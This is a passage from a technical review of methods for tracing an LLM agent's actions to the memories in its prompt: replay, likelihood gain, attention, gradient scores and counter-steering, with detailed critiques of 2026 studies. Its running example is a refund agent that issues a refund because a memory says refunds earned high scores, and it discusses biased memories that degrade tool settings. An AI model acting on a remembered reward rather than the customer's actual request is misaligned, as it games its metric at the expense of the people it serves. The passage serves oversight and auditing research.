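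The two kinds of replay apply here too. If the operator removes A from the history but keeps L as it is, nothing changes, so A's direct effect is zero. To find A's total effect, the operator has to rebuild L without A and run the agent with the new L.

Rebuilding a memory can itself introduce large changes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 write lessons from the correct solutions to 19 puzzles that it could already solve without memory. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, but only 52.6% by the tenth round when it updated them after each puzzle. In a simulated household, updating lessons in batches led to success rates 17 to 38 percentage points lower than writing them from the same records in a single pass.

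An operator who deletes A and rebuilds L in a different order could therefore mistake the effect of the new order for the effect of A. For a fair comparison, the operator would keep the other records in the same order and groups, and rebuild L several times with A and several times without it.

Chaining takes less computation, but it requires the prompt the model used to write the lesson, L. If L receives 0.60 of the influence on the refund, and A received 0.50 of the influence on L, A's share through L is 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. After ten rewrites, the chain has ten such links, and errors in the scores can compound. If a commercial model wrote the lesson, the operator has to rebuild it or score the link with another model.

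Both methods need the original records. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping raw experiences because agents given them did about as well as agents given condensed lessons. An operator also needs the raw experiences to trace a lesson to its source.

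## Agent studies that combine internal signals with interventions

Tracing a lesson to its source matters only if the agent uses the lesson. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use the lessons they are given. They changed the memories in agents' prompts and measured the effect on success. They also computed a gradient score from inside the model. Their study therefore combines an internal signal with an intervention, as did Hong and colleagues, who both read and masked attention heads.

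### Raw and condensed experience in self-evolving agents

Self-evolving agents improve by storing and reusing experience while the model's parameters stay fixed. Zhao and colleagues tested four existing systems with 13 models on nine benchmarks.

| System | Memories in the prompt | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Two to six successful runs from similar tasks, plus general lessons; the memory is complete before testing | Wikipedia questions, household, online shop |
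| Dynamic Cheatsheet | The three most similar past problems with their solutions, plus heuristics that the agent updates as it works | Maths, science and engineering questions |
| ReasoningBank | Three condensed lessons and no raw experience | Websites (WebArena) |
| G-Memory | Raw runs and condensed lessons that several agents share | Fact checking, household |

They removed the raw or condensed section of the prompt entirely, or changed it in one of these ways:

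| Change | Raw experience | Condensed experience |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Keep the introductory line, delete the runs | Keep the introductory line, delete the lessons |
| Irrelevant | Runs from unrelated tasks | Generic statements unrelated to the task |
| Shuffle | Steps in random order | Not used |
| Corrupt | Not used | Error markers in place of some words |
| Filler | Not used | Strings of symbols |

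Changing raw experience usually lowered success a lot, while changes to condensed experience usually had little effect. In one test in the simulated household, G-Memory running on Qwen3-235B succeeded on 78.4% of 134 tasks. Replacing its human-selected reference runs with irrelevant ones cut this to 47.8%, but replacing its lessons with symbols left it at 77.6%, a difference of one task. Emptying the runs that the agents had collected themselves lowered success by 6.8 percentage points, or nine tasks, which chance could largely explain.

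The difference between raw and condensed experience also appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In ExpeL, where the model writes its own lessons, larger models still showed little sensitivity to changes in those lessons, even though they should write better ones.

Neither kind of experience had much effect on questions that a model can often answer from its training. With Qwen3-32B, ExpeL answered 62 of 100 questions correctly on one set and 48 of 100 on another. Across the seven changes, its scores ranged from 63 to 65 on the first set and from 43 to 47 on the second. These differences are well within sampling error.

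The changes to raw and condensed experience aren't equally severe, though. In the printed example of an irrelevant run, the question is where Clara Novello's father was born, but the agent searches for two mathematicians and answers "yes". An agent that imitates this will probably do worse than one with no example at all. The irrelevant lessons, such as that art expresses human creativity and emotion, are harmless by comparison.

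The corrupted lessons are also still readable. In the printed example, error markers replace a few words, but the advice to look up a person's exact name is intact. An agent could follow that advice, and corrupting the lesson would still appear to make no difference. Raw runs show an agent how to write valid commands. Emptying them removes this guidance too, so some of the drop in success may have little to do with what happened in the earlier tasks.

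### When presence matters more than content

Removing the lessons but leaving the raw runs in the prompt is a form of leave-one-out, so the runs could make up for the missing lessons. ReasoningBank avoids this problem because its prompt contains only condensed lessons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success in all four groups of web tasks. But corrupting them, or replacing them with irrelevant statements or symbols, lowered success very little and sometimes raised it slightly. Zhao and colleagues report similar results for Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models.

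Replacing memory A with a block of symbols might likewise have kept the refund agent issuing refunds, so the operator should check any removal by also trying a neutral replacement.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents may benefit from superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text. The introductory line alone could also make a difference. In ExpeL, the agent reads that it has gathered experience on a similar task and should use that experience as a reference, which may make it work more carefully.

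Another possibility is that the lessons' content helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the agent succeeds on eight only because of good lessons and fails on eight only because of bad ones. Replacing all the lessons with symbols would leave the average unchanged, even though 16 outcomes depended on them. These offsetting effects can't explain why removing the whole section hurt performance, so the introductory line or the presence of text would still have to contribute.

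Zhao and colleagues found tasks that an agent completed without lessons and failed with them. In one, a customer asked how much refund to expect, including shipping, for an order cancelled in 2022. Without lessons, the agent opened an order's details and reported $365.42. With lessons, it wrote that, according to a memory, it should not open the details if the total was already visible. It skipped that step and reported $2,126.32 for an order dated October 2022.

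The evaluator marked the first answer correct and the second wrong. However, another case in the paper dates the $365.42 order to May 2023, so the two marks may be reversed. One pair of runs can't rule out chance, but the lesson seems to have changed what the agent did. Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness in terms of behavior, yet they mostly measure success, which can hide or misrepresent a change like this.

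### A gradient score for parts of the prompt

To find out why agents neglect condensed lessons, Zhao and colleagues divided ExpeL's prompt into four segments: the instructions, the condensed lessons, the raw runs, and the current task so far. They scored each segment on open-weight Qwen3 models. For each pair of tokens $i$ and $j$ in an attention head, the formula they give amounts to

$$A_{ij}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}}\right|$$

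where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is lower when the model gives the output a higher probability. They call this integrated gradients, but it is attention times gradient at a single point, with no baseline or path. It also discards the gradient's sign, so it can't show whether a lesson favoured the action or opposed it.

The scores they plot come from a simpler calculation. To save memory, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's embedding, took its length, and averaged over the tokens. They justify this by citing earlier work in which these lengths correlated strongly with the attention-based score. They presumably also used the vectors inside the network, since the plots have a value for every layer.

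On household tasks, condensed lessons scored low in every layer of Qwen3-32B. Raw runs scored moderately, and the current task dominated the later layers. The smaller Qwen3 models showed similar patterns. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is biased towards its immediate context and so makes little use of the lessons.

One of their results casts doubt on the score. When they deleted the lessons but kept the introductory line, the segment's score rose in the early and middle layers. They suggest that the model first processes the empty slot as potentially informative and then detects that it is empty.

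Averaging could explain the rise more simply. If the introduction has ten tokens that average 0.30 and the lessons have forty that average 0.05, removing the lessons raises the segment's average from 0.10 to 0.30, even if the introduction's scores stay the same.

The score also covers only the prompt just before the agent's last action. By then, a lesson about where to search may have affected several earlier steps, and that influence would be counted as coming from the current task. A low score for the lessons is therefore evidence of a small direct effect on the last action, but only weak evidence about their total effect on the run.

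Both the gradient score and the interventions indicate that, on average, ExpeL's lessons matter less than its raw runs. This doesn't show that the score can identify an influential lesson in a particular run. To test that, an investigator would have to check whether removing the highest-scoring lessons changes the agent's actions more than removing the others does.

In a follow-up by the same group, *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents chose when to consult their memory. An agent requested memories by writing a trigger word in its reasoning, and the software added them before its next action. Across four systems and seven models, this worked better than adding memories once at the start or at every step. Removing memories at the points the agent had chosen lowered success, and adding them at random points brought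 no comparable gain.

Agents tended to ask for help when they were less certain, as measured by how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. The trigger shows an operator when the agent asked for help, which an ordinary retrieval log can't, but it doesn't show whether the agent then followed what it retrieved. The follow-up also suggests that agents sometimes neglect lessons because they receive them at the wrong time.

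### Likelihood gain by step

An operator usually needs to explain a single run, and averages over many tasks can't do that. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for explaining single runs. Their opening example resembles the refund case. A customer asks about a delayed shipment, and the agent issues a refund because it remembers that refunds earned high scores. This example isn't one of the eight runs they tested.

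The method splits the run into components $C_1, C_2, \dots$, each of which is a user message, a thought, a tool result or a retrieved memory. It keeps the final action $a$ fixed, reveals the components one at a time, and records how much each one raises the action's log-probability:

$$g_i = \log P(a \mid C_1,\dots,C_i) - \log P(a \mid C_1,\dots,C_{i-1})$$

This requires scoring the action once per component. Each partial history extends the one before it, so software can reuse most of the computation.

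The result depends on the order of the components. Suppose the memories in the refund case appear in the order C, A, B. The refund's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.75 and then to 0.80, so A gains 2.01 and B gains 0.06. If the order is C, B, A, then B gains 2.00 and A gains 0.08. Whichever redundant memory comes first gets nearly all the credit. Shapley values avoid this by averaging over every order.

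Using the run's order makes sense for steps that happened at different times, because a tool result at step 5 couldn't have influenced a thought at step 2. It makes less sense for memories retrieved together, since their order in the prompt may be arbitrary.

Scoring a long command as a whole can also give too much credit to text that supplies its details. Suppose the refund command includes an eight-digit order number from the customer's message. Without the message, the model has about a one in 100 million chance of guessing the number, so including the message adds about 18 to the command's log-probability, while memory A adds 2. The message would rank first even if it had no effect on the choice between a refund and the tracking tool. To avoid this, the operator can score only the tokens that select the tool.

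The method also scores the action at points where the agent would normally have kept thinking, so it has the same weakness as forcing the agent to answer early and can miss a memory's influence on the plan.

### What the eight runs show

Qian and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct both to run the agent and to score its actions, so the scores describe the model that made the decisions. They designed seven of the eight runs and took one from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. They meant memory to drive the action in three runs and tools in the other five.

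In one memory run, a financial adviser instructed to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 ergonomic chair. The user had previously ignored its advice, bought an expensive laptop, and earned $800 with it. The user's report about the laptop had the largest gain, and within that report, the sentence about the $800 ranked first.

In another case, a fitness coach recommends low-impact exercises to a user who had injured a knee. The coach's own earlier reply, which acknowledged the injury and set out a safer plan, had the largest gain. The retrieved memory also scored high. An operator who looked only at the top component would trace the advice to the earlier reply, even though the user's report of the injury had prompted that reply.

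The GAIA run shows how shared words can affect the score. The agent wrongly answered "Belarus" after a web search returned an article with "Belarusian" in its title. That search result had the largest gain, and the title was among its highest-scoring sentences. The search result is a plausible source of the mistake, but seeing "Belarusian" would make "Belarus" more likely even if the agent had chosen its answer for another reason.

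After finding the most influential components, the method scores the sentences $s$ in each one. It adds the leave-one-out score, which Qian and colleagues call Drop, to a score called Hold, which compares the sentence alone with the full history:

$$\mathrm{Hold}(s) = \log P(a \mid s) - \log P(a \mid C_{\le i})$$

Here $C_{\le i}$ is the history up to and including the component. The full-history terms of Drop and Hold cancel in the sum, which leaves

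$$\log P(a \mid s) - \log P(a \mid C_{\le i} \setminus s)$$

The score is therefore the action's log-probability with only that sentence minus its log-probability with everything except that sentence. If memories A and B were sentences and C stayed in the prompt as background, A would score log 0.75 − log 0.74 = 0.01 and B would score −0.01. A sentence with no influence would score log 0.10 − log 0.80 = −2.08. A and B would rank far above it, so the score handles redundancy better than leave-one-out does, but their near-zero scores would be misleading as effect sizes.

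Hold scores the action with a single sentence as the entire prompt. This is a drawback because few agents receive a prompt without instructions or a user request.

Qian and colleagues compared this score with leave-one-out, ContextCite, and gradient saliency. Hit@1 is the share of components for which a method's top-ranked sentence matches one that people had marked, and Hit@3 is the share for which at least one of its top three sentences does.

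| Method | Hit@1 | Hit@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop plus Hold | 0.9375 | 1.0000 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.8125 | 0.9375 |
| ContextCite | 0.8125 | 0.9375 |
| Saliency | Uncertain | 1.0000 |

At least one copy of the paper gives saliency's Hit@1 as 0.0230, which is almost certainly an error. The other scores are multiples of 1/16, which suggests that the test covered 16 components, so the smallest possible nonzero score would be 0.0625. The intended figure may be 0.9230, since 12 hits out of 13 would give 0.923, but this is only a guess.

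The gradient calculation for saliency ran out of memory on long runs. Saliency therefore couldn't be ranked fairly against the other scoring methods, because its scores cover only the runs that fitted. Qian and colleagues mention attention as another possible method but didn't test it.

The differences between the other methods are also small. Scores of 0.9375 and 0.8125 correspond to 15 and 13 hits out of 16, and a difference of two components is not enough to establish that one method is better.

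The reference answers also limit what the test can show. Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to the action, and a sentence counted only if all five had marked it. This procedure measures how plausible a sentence seems as a cause, and it favours obvious causes. In seven of the eight runs, Qian and colleagues had also designed the scenario around a particular cause. Deleting the top-ranked sentence and letting the agent act again would have tested whether that sentence influenced the action.

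The Hit@1 scores measure only the choice of sentences within components the method had already selected. The evidence for the likelihood gains is Qian and colleagues' own reading of the eight runs.

### Memories that change a tool's settings

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, changed agents' memories and recorded what the agents did. They studied cases where a personal preference affects unrelated work. For example, a user who likes to skim novels asks an agent to merge a large product catalogue, and the agent chooses a quick validation instead of a comprehensive one.

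Their benchmark has 105 such scenarios. Each comes with five or six biased memories, which describe a trait such as impatience or thrift, and a matching set of neutral memories with the same structure, length and level of detail. A fixed set of rules checks which of the tool's important settings got worse than they were without any memories. If $r_b$ and $r_n$ are the shares of settings that got worse with biased and neutral memories, the drift is

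$$\Delta = r_b - r_n$$

The test replaces biased memories with neutral ones, so the mere presence of memories can't explain the drift. Across eight models, biased memories made 38% to 83% of the settings worse, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral ones. These rates don't estimate how often drift happens in practice, because the researchers had a model repeatedly rewrite the scenarios to maximize drift.

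The rewriting also tended to put words from the tool's settings into the memories. To test the effect of this overlap, Dabas and colleagues gave each scenario biased memories from another scenario with the same trait and no shared words. Drift fell from 0.742 to 0.632 in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.430 to 0.177 in GPT-5.4. Shared words therefore increased the drift in both models, but both still drifted without them.

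The comparison replaces the whole set of memories, so it doesn't identify which one changed a setting. But it does show that judging relevance isn't enough to find the causes. A filter that asked Qwen3-8B to keep only relevant memories removed every biased memory in the benchmark, so an operator who searched only among relevant memories would have missed all of them.

### Attention and the wording of memories

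Dabas and colleagues examined the internals of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They supplied the tool call up to the setting under study, so that the next token would be the setting's value. Every measurement therefore comes from the point where the agent chooses between "quick" and "comprehensive", which avoids averaging over a whole command.

They measured attention at that point, averaged over all heads in layers 40 to 79, and compared biased with neutral memories. With biased memories, the model attended more to the memory section and less to the user's request, the tool's description and the part of the call already written. Substantial attention also moved to formatting markers, so the memories didn't receive all the attention that the other parts lost. These markers contain no information about the task, and some may be attention sinks.

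Within the memory section, the increase was concentrated on memories that shared words with the setting's name or its worse value. In layer 75, these received much more attention than other biased memories. From this pattern alone, one could easily conclude that the shared words caused the drift.

Dabas and colleagues tested that explanation by replacing the shared words with synonyms. Drift fell 28%, from 0.331 to 0.237. The words highlighted by attention did contribute, but most of the drift remained without them, so the attention weights did not identify most of its cause.

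The synonym test gives direct evidence about the words but only indirect evidence about attention. To test whether the shift in attention caused the drift, an investigator could keep the biased memories and scale the attention they receive back to the level that neutral memories get. If the setting returned to its normal value, the extra attention would be a cause of the drift. Otherwise, the shift could be a side effect of a choice the model had already computed in earlier layers.

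### Steering against the bias

Dabas and colleagues also looked for a direction in the model's internal vectors that corresponds to each trait. For thrift, they ran the model once with instructions to be thrifty in every tool call and once with instructions to do the opposite. Subtracting the average vector of the second set of runs from that of the first gives a steering vector $v$. They then measured how far a set of memories $M$ moves the model in that direction:

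$$\pi_M = \frac{(h_M - h_\varnothing)\cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $h_M$ and $h_\varnothing$ are the vectors at the decisive token with and without the memories. For all five traits, biased memories moved the model further along $v$ than neutral ones did, and the gap grew in the middle and late layers. Memories about someone's private life thus had an internal effect similar to that of a direct instruction.

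To test whether this direction controls the setting, they took the 66 scenarios in which biased memories had changed the tool call and pushed the model's vectors the opposite way in layers 40 to 79. This procedure, called counter-steering, restored the correct value in 49 of the 66 calls, or 74%. They computed each scenario's direction from other scenarios with the same trait, so it didn't rely on the answer to the case they were testing.

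Counter-steering gives much better evidence of a cause than the attention measurements do, because it involves changing the model and observing the result. It shows that the direction can control the setting, but not quite that the memories acted through that direction. Steering the model away from thrift, like telling it to spare no expense, might correct a cheap setting whatever had caused it.

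A closer test would remove only the shift that the memories added along $v$, bringing $\pi_M$ back to zero. If the correct value returned, the memories' influence on the setting would depend on that shift. Applying equally large shifts in random directions would also show how many of the 49 corrections any disturbance could produce.

Counter-steering can't identify which memory drove the action either. If three memories each push the model towards thrift, reversing the push doesn't show how much each one contributed. To find out, the operator could measure $\pi_M$ with each memory removed in turn, and then check the result by letting the agent choose the setting again.

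Dabas and colleagues ran the internal analysis on one model, with one tool call per scenario. They studied the settings of a fixed tool, so we don't know whether a similar direction would control the refund agent's choice between two tools.

### Comparing the methods

*DriftGuard* (2026), a study of detecting harmful memory changes while an agent is running, argues that interventions on a model's internal activations can't identify the retrieved memory that caused a behavior. This is true of counter-steering and of masking a head everywhere, but not as a general rule, because an investigator can also block a head's attention to one memory. *DriftGuard* adds that replay methods estimate effects after the fact, which makes them hard to use when an agent has to respond quickly.

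In the table, $n$ is the number of memories in the prompt, and a run means processing one prompt. "Log-probabilities" means access to the probability of text that the operator supplies. Operators without this access can count actions instead, but they need many more runs.

| Method | Access | Cost | Claim it supports | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval log | Text | None | The memory was in the prompt | Includes memories that had no influence |
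| Agent's own account | Text | One question | The memory is a candidate worth testing | A convincing but false reason |
| Leave-one-out | Log-probabilities | $n+1$ runs | The action depends on this memory, given the others | Near-zero scores for duplicates |
| Each memory alone | Log-probabilities | $n+1$ runs | The memory can raise the action's probability by itself | Misses memories that work only together |
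| Neutral replacement | Log-probabilities | $n+1$ runs or more | The memory's content matters | The replacement misleads the agent |
| ContextCite | Log-probabilities | 32 to 256 runs | The memory's average effect over many partial prompts | Treats overlapping effects as additive |
| Shapley values | Log-probabilities | $2^n$ runs if exact | The memory's share of a joint effect | Differs from the effect of deleting the memory |
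| Likelihood gain by step | Log-probabilities | One scoring per step | The action became more likely when this step appeared | Credits whichever duplicate came first |
| Regenerated replay | Text | Many complete reruns | The memory's total effect, including through reasoning | Noise, and reruns that diverge |
| Chained scores | Depends on the scoring method | One scoring per link | A possible route from the memory through the reasoning | Errors compound from link to link |
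| Average attention | Open weights | One run | Heads read from the memory's position | High weights on memories that didn't change the action |
| AttnTrace | Open weights | About 30 short runs | The model attends strongly to this text when writing the action | May miss lessons that don't resemble the action |
| AT2 | Open weights | About 64,000 runs once, then less than one per response | A prediction of what removal would do | Treats overlapping effects as additive |
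| Masking retrieval heads | Open weights | A set of reruns | The heads contribute to the behavior | Doesn't identify the memory that the heads read |
| Gradient times input | Open weights | One forward and one backward pass | The action is sensitive to small changes in the memory | Near-zero scores where the effect has levelled off |
| Integrated gradients | Open weights | Usually 20 to 300 of both passes | The memory's share of the difference from a baseline | Can't separate redundant from necessary memories |
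| Relevance propagation | Open weights | One forward and one backward pass | The memory's share of the output score under fixed rules | Varies with how the network implements a function |
| Attribution graphs | Open weights and a trained transcoder | High, including work by hand | A hypothesis about the steps from memory to action | Omits why heads attended to the memory |
| Counter-steering | Open weights | Runs to find a direction, then one rerun per action | An internal direction can control the action | Corrects an action that had a different cause |
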